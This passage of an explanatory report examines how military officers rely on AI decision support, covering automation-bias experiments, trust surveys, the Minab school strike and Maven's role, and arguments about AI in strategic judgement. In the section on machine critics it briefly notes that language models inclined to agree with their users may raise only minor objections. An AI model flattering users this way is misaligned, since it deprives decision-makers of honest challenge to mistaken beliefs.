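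The reason the cadets did better is less clear. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and 14 per cent of those tested answered both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think the training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. There is some reason for doubt, because knowledge of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice in their model. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit.

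The cadets were also influenced more than the civilians by what the screen said about an adviser's testing, whether the adviser was AI or human. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians switched about as often either way. In a real headquarters, it is sensible to consider how much testing an adviser has had, provided the testing was honest and took place in similar conditions. It did not help in the experiment, because the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others.

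Even if training explains the result, most officers have not had it. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

### Seeing the advice first

In both experiments, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. But command software such as Maven usually presents its detections and ranked options first.

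A commander who sees the software's advice before forming an opinion may do worse. Suppose the commander of the division at the river has studied the map and leans towards crossing upstream at night. If the software then recommends forcing the bridge, the disagreement is a reason to ask questions. A commander who starts with the recommendation has no earlier opinion to compare it with, and may read the map looking for reasons to support it. Such a commander may also never think of a plan the software left out. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission like this one.

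But people are often reluctant to change an answer they have already given, so a commander with no prior view may more readily accept a good recommendation. Neither experiment varied the order, so they cannot show which effect is larger.

An Australian experiment presented advice more as officers see it in practice, with the AI's labels on the screen along with the scene. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a stranger with a gun, a camera or a phone approaching or walking past the team. Trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only after they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels that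 imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

The software's labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Some military ethicists expect such software to prevent mistaken killings, while others fear that soldiers will take less care when they can blame a machine. Dobos and colleagues point out that both sides assume soldiers will pay attention to the software.

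In the clearer version of one set of clips, the trainees made the right decision about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. These figures are a rough calculation from the published estimates, but if they are right, the trainees usually shot the person with the camera. A correct label ought to have prevented some of these mistakes.

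One possible reason it did not is that the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored them completely. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The result may not apply to senior commanders. The trainees could watch the stranger and judge for themselves, but a theatre commander rarely sees the raw evidence for a target.

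### A replica of a real targeting tool

*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), used a task closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The aversion was weaker when the tool explained its recommendations.

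Some of this reluctance may have been good judgement, since wrongly approving such a strike can do far more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Explanations are useful only if they help officers tell good recommendations from bad ones. If explanations lead officers to accept more of both, officers may reject good advice less often, but they will also approve more bad strikes.

The finding is hard to reconcile with reports that Israeli officers approved Lavender's recommendations in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think such early reports were probably wrong, and that how officers used Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

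But even if the reports are right, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds does not necessarily trust the software. The officer may be under orders to work fast, or may expect criticism for holding up a strike. Experiments cannot easily reproduce this pressure, and volunteers who know that researchers are watching may take more care than usual. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute errors to leaders' decisions, rather than to operators' automation bias, when leaders set procedures that require staff to rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants.

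### What officers say they trust

Research on more senior officers has mostly measured opinions instead of decisions. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American military will draw its generals and admirals from this group. In an article for Modern War Institute, Lushenko reports nearly 100 high-quality responses and acknowledges that this convenience sample does not represent the military as a whole.

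The survey was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of invented cases to measure how much each feature matters. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of a new AI technology in a large war against a major power, using a five-point scale from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect on trust |
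|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | Full autonomy instead of control shared with humans | −0.09 |
| Regulation | International instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Collecting intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Contribution to the mission | High instead of medium | +0.05 |

Civilian deaths changed trust by about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale, while precision changed it by less than half a point. Saving soldiers' lives raised trust, but mattered less than civilian deaths. Trust did not clearly depend on whether the technology was based on the ground, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it.

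Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But an officer who reports distrusting a technology that kills hundreds of civilians may expect it to perform reliably and still find the deaths unacceptable. The large effect of civilian deaths on reported trust is therefore good evidence of what officers care about, but weaker evidence of how they would judge a machine's recommendation.

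The survey is also less relevant to advice to commanders than its title suggests, because officers rated a technology that Army forces were using for purposes such as strikes and relaying communications, not software that advises a commander on strategy. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that researchers who disagree repeat the survey with strategic scenarios.

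Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. These younger respondents were more trusting than the war-college officers, and more willing to accept a less accurate technology if it contributed a great deal to the mission. Generals may therefore behave differently from the West Point cadets.

Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues (2025) of senior officers at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, and reports that these officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans. Judging by its title, the study is about human augmentation, the use of technology to enhance soldiers' own abilities, so it is at best indirect evidence about AI advice. *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading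 the adoption of AI. It lists technical limits and legal accountability among the difficulties of using AI in battlefield command. Such interviews can help explain why officers hesitate, but they don't measure how often officers would follow bad advice.

In the West Point study, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while more civilians agreed than disagreed, by 27 points. This is consistent with the cadets' lower error rate. But in the statistical model, people's opinions of AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice. In the much larger nine-country survey, people with more trust in AI were more likely to switch when the screen described the AI as well tested. Opinions seem to have some influence on behaviour, but a headquarters could not find out whether its staff over-relied on a tool just by asking them.

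### The Vincennes and the Patriot missiles

Trusting machines too much and trusting them too little have both killed people in real operations. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The passengers would probably have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

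American Patriot missile crews needed to trust their system less during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when their batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The established practice was also to leave the system on its automated settings.

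A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would therefore have made one accident less likely and the other more likely. The crews needed a way to tell whether the machine was right in each case. More sceptical operators might still not have prevented the Patriot accidents, because the reliance on automation was partly policy. People remember these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases don't show how common each error is.

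### Generals, staffs and months of use

No public study appears to have measured how serving generals, working with a staff and under pressure, respond to a real tool's advice over several months. Kahn and colleagues describe their 2026 paper as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They list mid-career and late-career officers among the groups that researchers still need to test. Lushenko surveyed senior officers, but acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

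It is hard to predict how generals would differ from cadets. Generals' experience should help them notice a bad plan, but it might also make them confident enough to reject good recommendations. In the nine-country experiment, civilians who had done well in practice were generally less likely to take advice. Their confidence came from five practice rounds with immediate feedback, while a general's may come from a different kind of war than the one being fought.

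Generals also rarely get advice straight from the software. An analyst, a targeting officer and a lawyer may all have approved a proposed target before a general sees it. Few errors should remain if each of them checks the evidence independently, but their approvals add almost nothing to the software's recommendation if each assumes that someone else has checked it. Experiments on people working alone cannot show which is more common. Kahn and colleagues suggest team-based laboratory experiments to test the effect of instructions from superiors.

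Trust may also change over months of use. Lushenko cites research in which users began with high trust in AI and lost it as they saw the AI make mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that users come to trust a tool more when it is consistently accurate. In a headquarters, trust probably depends on how often the staff find out that the tool was wrong. Participants in the aircraft experiments learned about their practice mistakes immediately, but a headquarters that strikes the wrong building may not learn of the mistake for weeks, if ever. Its staff could therefore become more confident in a tool because they haven't heard about its errors.

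## What part did AI play in the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The error seems to have begun with an old database entry that listed the building as military. No AI tool created that entry, but AI may have made the strike more likely by helping staffs select targets faster than they could check them. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry have reportedly listed overreliance on AI among several causes, but the Pentagon has not published the inquiry.

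### Two missiles on a school day

The first air strikes began at 9:45 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, and by 10 staff at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school were reportedly asking parents to collect their children, according to The American Prospect's *Negligence in Action* (2026). Just under an hour later, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the building before many families had arrived.

The most detailed public findings come from a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran. YAC News, an activist outlet, quotes the mission's September report at length in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The mission used interviews, satellite images, videos and analysis of the munitions, and found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs,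 where the second killed many of them. Wikipedia's *2026 Minab school attack* cites witness accounts of three strikes.

The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The mission counted seven detonation points across the two sites, while Amnesty International (2026) reports direct strikes on the school and 12 structures in the base. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missiles worked properly and the mistake was in choosing the target, the step that Maven supports.

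### How many people died

| Reported deaths | Who reports the figure |
|---|---|
| 150 | Sum of a breakdown from Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, on 3 March |
| At least 156 | UN fact-finding mission |
| At least 157 | Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm |
| 168 | Iranian authorities; Amnesty International also uses this figure |
| 175 to 180 | Iranian media; several Western outlets report at least 175 |

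Outsiders have struggled to check these figures. AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) reports that foreign journalists need explicit permission to work outside Tehran and that the agency could not reach the site. Airwars (2026), which last updated its assessment in October, also reports at least 95 people wounded.

Counts of the children vary less. *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) reproduces Mizan's breakdown of 66 boys, 54 girls, 26 teachers and four parents. That makes 120 children, although the agency announced "at least 110". Iranian authorities later published pictures of 119 children. Bloomberg's figure is at least 123, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026).

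An early figure of more than 160 children killed is probably too high. Al-Monitor (2026) attributes it to a separate panel of UN experts, who were citing reports. The figure is close to Iran's total death toll, so someone may have mistaken that total for the number of children killed.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has publicly confirmed very little about how the strike happened. Most of the reported sequence of events comes from unnamed officials who spoke to American news organisations.

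| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The school occupied land that had been part of a military compound | Supported by satellite images |
| The main target database still listed the site as military | Reported from unnamed officials |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to that database | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence was out of date | Reported by CNN, not officially confirmed |
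| Planners compressed the time for targeting | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff contributed | Reported from unnamed officials |
| Maven recommended the site | Reported by Bloomberg; how much this mattered is disputed |
| A person approved the strike | Officials describe this as the general rule; no published record for this strike |
| An American missile hit the school | Partly acknowledged by the US; the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it |

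*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on accounts from officials involved in the inquiry. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base. A playground and sports markings had also appeared years before the attack. At least some intelligence analysts noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

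The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes one of these analysts, who flagged the changes in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

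The Decoder credits the story of the note to the Los Angeles Times. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026), a forum repost of an article from the Russian broadcaster RT, credits nearly identical details to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg probably carried the same investigation, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

The New York Times, which The Decoder also cites, reported that the military used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, when the analyst noticed the school. The imagery may therefore have already shown the playground. If so, the military needed someone to look at it carefully more than it needed a new picture.

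The reported warnings are especially important because they would have reached the people making the decision. In July, PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. PressTV is Iranian state media, but the claim is CNN's. Even if nobody at headquarters had seen the analyst's note, such a warning would have shown a commander that the entry needed another check, though not that the building was a school.

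American targeting doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

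The UN mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is hard to fit with the other evidence. If it is right, the old, uncorrected record was not the only reason for the strike, and planners may have felt they had to act before the commander left. But American officials did not answer the mission's requests for information, and Bloomberg's account, as Chennamkulath tells it, centres on that record.

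### Cuts to the staff who protect civilians

Before the war, the Pentagon had reduced the staff responsible for preventing civilian harm. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, describes the civilian-protection office as "gutted" and reports that investigators counted staffing cuts among the causes of the strike. By the end of August, NPR was reporting that the Pentagon was exploring whether to restore part of its civilian-protection programme.

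The staff cuts plausibly contributed to the strike. Officers who build a target list are looking for military sites, and may not notice a playground unless it is somebody's job to look for one. But the building had already stayed on the target list through several reviews, so investigators would need to show that the missing staff would have reviewed this target using something other than the faulty database.

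The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI was also understaffed, with three of its 10 authorised posts filled as of February 2026, the month of the strike (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office is separate from the civilian-protection staff, and no public evidence links its vacancies to Minab.

### An inquiry that remains unpublished

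American officials knew within hours that their military was responsible, according to people involved in the inquiry cited in PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the Associated Press also found that the military had evidence almost immediately. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. By 11 March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had reported a preliminary military finding that a "targeting error" caused the deaths.

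The Pentagon then moved the inquiry to a higher level. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report carried in The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The RT article says investigators finished in April. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 23 October.

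American leaders have said little publicly about the attack. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made". Neither statement explains how the school became a target.

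The UN mission went much further, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. In its view, American forces knew of a substantial risk that they would hit a civilian building and acted recklessly. Its findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

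### Human error, overreliance and the final decision

Many people suspected within days of the strike that AI was involved, partly because of the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. One early report quoted a Pentagon programmer on the growing use of "a Claude-based system". Defense One (2026) objected that this description misrepresented Claude's role at Central Command, where Claude was one component of Maven. It remains unclear whether a language model had anything to do with this target.

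Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, offered the opposite explanation in March. The sources were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. Their account is not an official finding, but it fits the military's preliminary talk of a targeting error. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also holds people responsible. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs.

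Bloomberg's September report emphasized AI more. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the inquiry identified outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Erfan adds that staff relied on an AI system for work that used to take human analysts hours. The officials listed AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed anything, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is an overstatement.

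David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports this and Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the site. The case is unpublished, so Petraeus could offer only a belief, but he is very likely right. Cooper has also insisted that humans approve strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

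AI can play a large role even when a human makes the decision, because a person can approve a recommendation without adding anything to it. People also set the schedule, decided how much to rely on Maven and failed to update the database. Calling the strike a human error is therefore accurate, but that error may have included relying too much on AI.

### The same database without AI

Without AI, Central Command's staff would still have used the same database to plan the first day. An officer looking for IRGC naval sites would have found the Minab entry, which did not identify the building as a school. The military also planned to attack the neighbouring base, so staff would probably have considered the building anyway.

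Similar mistakes happened long before Maven existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Officials had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Even without any software error, AI could still have made a wrong strike more likely by increasing the number of targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that one entry in every 200 is dangerously out of date and that nobody catches any of them. A staff that strikes 100 targets has about a 39 per cent chance of hitting at least one wrong site. If it strikes 1,000, the chance is more than 99 per cent, and it should expect to hit about five wrong sites.

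How far this applies to Minab depends on how high the building ranked on the target list. A staff without AI would also have struck it if it was among the first 100 targets, but if it was the 800th, they might not have reached it that day and might have had time to discover the mistake. Staffs can also prepare long lists by hand before a planned war, so the first day might have included many hundreds of targets even without AI.

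The strike could therefore easily have happened without AI, which makes it hard to call AI the main cause. Maven may still have contributed, because two failures can each make an accident more likely even if it could have happened with only one of them.

### The same AI with a slower review

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check sources outside the database. An officer could spend an hour comparing the database entry with Maven's recommendation and find that they matched. If Maven took the classification from the same database, the match would not show that the classification was correct, because both would contain the same old error.

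A reviewer who looked at a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. The UN mission described the school as clearly identifiable, and an analyst had recognised it seven years earlier. Even a quick search of a public map might have raised doubts. The strike would probably not have happened if reviewers had had enough time and a rule requiring them to check old entries against fresh evidence.

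Such a review would not have taken much staff time. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would need 500 hours, which six analysts could do in a little over two weeks. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they could presumably have left time for the review. Only targets that appeared at the last minute would have needed a rushed check. The Minab building had been in the database for years, although the intelligence about a visiting commander, if the UN mission is right about it, could have been recent.

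This makes compressed review a stronger explanation than the use of AI itself. But the two are connected, because Maven's main attraction is speed. According to Katrina Manson, as reported by GZERO Media (2026), the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. She says commanders still make the final call, but the process beneath them moves so fast that cross-checking is getting harder. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics made a similar point at a hearing in Washington in September.

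A headquarters can decide how to use the time that software saves. If Maven prepares a target in ten minutes instead of two hours, staff could spend half an hour of the saved time on a careful check and still work three times as fast as before, or spend none of it on checking and work 12 times as fast. The reports of compressed timelines suggest that Central Command was closer to the second choice.

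### Biased officers and rushed procedures

Overreliance on AI can be the fault of an individual or an institution. Automation bias is an individual's error. At Minab, it would mean that the approving officer could see the warning about old intelligence, had time to call up a recent image, and approved the strike anyway because Maven had recommended it.

Institutional overreliance means that an organisation arranges its work so that people have to rely on a tool more than its accuracy warrants. An officer might distrust Maven completely and still approve the school if they had two minutes for each target, no access to the tool that holds the analyst's note, and a commander waiting for the list.

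One way to tell an individual mistake from a faulty procedure is to ask whether other competent officers in the same job would have caught the error. If most would have, the officer who missed it probably made an individual mistake, but if nearly all would have approved the strike, the procedure was at fault.

The public evidence on Minab suggests that the procedure was mainly at fault. The approving officer did not build the database, leave the analyst's tool unconnected, cut the civilian-protection staff or set the timetable for the first day. If the officer had no way of seeing the analyst's note, it cannot be evidence of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues likewise hold leaders responsible for errors of this kind.

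The bypassed warnings are harder to classify. Commanders may have ignored them because they trusted the software, which would be automation bias at a senior level, or they may have understood the risk and gone ahead to keep to the schedule, in which case the software had not misled them. The UN mission's finding of recklessness is closer to the second explanation. The inquiry would have to disclose what the warnings were, who saw them and the reasons they gave for continuing to settle which explanation is right.

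The distinction affects what would prevent another such strike. Training like the West Point cadets' might help an officer who trusts software too readily, but it cannot give anyone more time or correct the database. Firing the officer who approved the strike would not help much either if a replacement had to work the same way.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Some targeting experts support this approach and told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might well have caught the Minab error, and a computer could run it on every database entry before a war began. But it would miss a school that does not appear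 on public maps, and reviewers might come to treat the lack of an alert as proof that a building is military.

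## Does AI support improve or distort strategic judgement?

AI support can give leaders better forecasts and more options, but there is little evidence that it helps them decide what a war should achieve. American forces used Maven to help strike thousands of targets in Iran, and nine months later their commander was still asking his staff what victory might mean. AI probably did not cause that confusion, but may have made it easier to overlook. Writers on AI and strategy disagree mainly about which part of a decision the software takes over.

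### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, argue that AI makes human judgement more important. Their argument comes from economics:

1. A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as where the enemy keeps its reserves. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result is worth.
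2. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so organisations will make many more predictions.
3. When something gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Cheaper bread, for example, sells more butter. In the same way, each new prediction needs somebody to decide what is at stake.
4. Data in war is usually poor and the judgements are hard, so machines can seldom take over the whole decision.

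The government in the first section has lost a coastal province. Software might estimate that the government has a 70 per cent chance of retaking it within three months, and that doing so would kill 8,000 people. Even an excellent estimate would not show whether the province is worth 8,000 lives.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement:

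| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The Minab strike resembles the top-right case, since the goal of hitting naval sites was clear but the record was wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) argues that good data also becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier, and that war may not supply it. One reason, given in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), is that wars are rare.

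One weakness in this argument is that prediction and judgement are hard to separate in practice. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) also defends the human role in command, but in an article for CSIS, Johnson expects the line between prediction and judgement to become increasingly blurred. For example, somebody has to define success before software can estimate a plan's chance of achieving it, and that definition is as much a judgement as setting the weights that rank two plans.

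Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft plans and argue for them. Even if a current model still works by prediction, a leader who asks it whether to retake a province will get a recommendation that implies a trade-off between lives and territory.

Finally, judgement can become more valuable without anyone exercising more of it. A headquarters that receives ten times as many predictions needs more judgement, but its commander has no more time to provide it.

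### More options and a machine critic

Optimists point to the limits of human leaders, who get tired, consider only a few options and work from a simplified picture of the war. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a collection of 13 articles on AI and the decision to go to war. Most of the contributors are worried, but one of them, Vold, suggests that AI could improve commanders' reasoning by narrowing down and ranking the possible courses of action, helping commanders picture how a situation might develop, and reducing the effects of fatigue. The software could do all of this without making the decision itself.

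More options are useful only if they differ in ways that matter. Software might produce 20 plans for retaking a lost province and no alternatives to retaking it. A leader who has compared all 20 may feel that the staff has been thorough, even though nobody has considered negotiating.

A machine critic could help with this problem. Suppose the government believes the invader will negotiate once it loses the main port. The staff could tell a language model to assume this belief is false and explain why. The model could also list signs that should already be visible if the belief were true, and propose a date by which the government should change course if the invader has not responded. Thunderforge's agents criticise draft war plans in a similar way, although they focus on military weaknesses.

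An officer who tells a general that the whole plan rests on a mistake may damage their own career. Software can flag the same mistake without that risk, which is a clear advantage, but it is also easier to ignore. A senior officer who is overruled can resign or later testify to the legislature, whereas a leader can close a program without facing either consequence.

An AI critic's usefulness also depends on what people ask it. The most dangerous assumptions are often the ones that everyone shares and nobody thinks to write down, so people may never ask the model to question them. A model that tends to agree with its user may also raise minor objections and leave the main belief unchallenged. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the simulated advisers hardly disagreed.

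The case for a machine critic therefore rests more on a plausible mechanism than on results. Testing whether such a critic works would be fairly difficult. Researchers could give a model old war plans and see whether it finds the assumption that failed, but its training data probably includes accounts of how those wars ended. Plans from unpublished exercises would make a fairer test.

### AI in decisions to go to war

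Erskine and Miller write about the decision whether to fight at all, which comes before the decisions most writers on military AI discuss. They describe how an automated defence system could respond on its own to an apparent attack, or a decision-support system could advise the leaders who decide.

They argue, roughly, that leaders will lean on AI advice and deliberate less themselves. In their account, AI already influences these decisions indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. Contractors working with American special forces have also built a tool to predict Taliban attacks. Governments fear falling behind their rivals, and technology companies have strong commercial reasons to sell them AI. People also tend to defer to machines, especially ones that write like a thoughtful person.

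Erskine and Miller expect several harms from this. One concerns deterrence. A government judging whether its rival will attack assumes that the people on the other side feel fear, hesitate and understand signals. That assumption may fail if the rival's leaders mostly approve what their software recommends. Another harm is that leaders who relied on an opaque model may not fully know why their state went to war, though a state should be able to explain this.

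Renic argues that, over the long term, reliance on AI decision support keeps leaders from developing the "tragic sensibility" they need to ask the right questions about war. Erskine and Davis argue that it would also make states worse at learning as institutions, and so less responsive to international criticism.

These harms should be compared with how leaders decide without AI. The American and British governments decided through human deliberation to invade Iraq in 2003, and a British inquiry later re-examined the reasons they had given. Leaders can also hide their motives or misunderstand them, so human decisions aren't always transparent either. AI advice would probably make decisions worse if it replaced careful debate, but it might improve them if it replaced a small group of advisers who all agreed with the leader.

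Erskine and Miller call more direct use of AI in these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but acknowledge that their proposal is speculative. Published accounts of AI in the Iran war mostly concern targets and planning, and do not show that a model advised President Trump on whether to start the war.

AI could still have affected the decision to go to war, without giving any advice about it, by making war look easier. A president who hears that the military can strike 1,000 targets in a day may conclude that the war will be short.

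Erskine and Miller also point out that a leader may receive several competing machine assessments. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly and could each build their own system. Erskine and Miller see this as a further complication, but it could be partly a benefit, because conflicting estimates give a president a reason to ask questions and a single agreed estimate may hide the disagreement.

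### Is command the wrong kind of problem?

A more basic objection is that AI cannot do the central work of command. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that decisions in war require abduction, whereas machine learning relies on induction. They think more data and computing power cannot close this gap at either the tactical or the strategic level.

Induction means generalising from past cases. If an enemy attacked at dawn in 40 of its last 50 battles, it will probably attack at dawn again. Abduction means finding the best explanation for a puzzling fact. If the same enemy suddenly stops using its radios, it may be preparing to attack or to withdraw, or it may have discovered that somebody is listening. The commander has to think of these explanations before choosing between them, and the true one may not resemble any past case.

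Hunter and Bowen consider undecidability the biggest hurdle for AI. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. They cite a proof about the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose rules let players build a working computer out of the cards. This means no program can always work out how a game will end, and the same is presumably true of war.

But there is no good reason to think human generals can solve undecidable problems either. A commander usually needs only a plan that is better than the enemy's, and software could help find one even if it can't solve every case.

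The claim about abduction is also open to doubt. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that AI is particularly valuable for abduction. In Pfaff's invented example, software detects that a group of armoured vehicles is too spread out for defence but too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They then adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation.

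In this example, the software finds the anomaly, people propose explanations, and the software tests them. This shows how AI could assist abduction, but not that AI could do it alone. Current language models can also propose explanations themselves. For a commander, how often those explanations include the true one matters more than whether the process counts as real abduction.

Hunter and Bowen, who submitted their article in November 2022, were writing about machine learning that does one narrow task. Their conclusion now seems too strong, but they are right that an enemy has a strong reason to do something that is not in the data. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly argue that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem.

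### A plan its commander cannot understand

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that if AI became very good at strategy, it would create a new dilemma, because the best plans might be ones commanders could not understand.

Hill and Blair's historical example is General Ulysses S. Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant marched deep into enemy territory without a secure supply line, contrary to the military thinking of the time. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. They compare Grant's decision with Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

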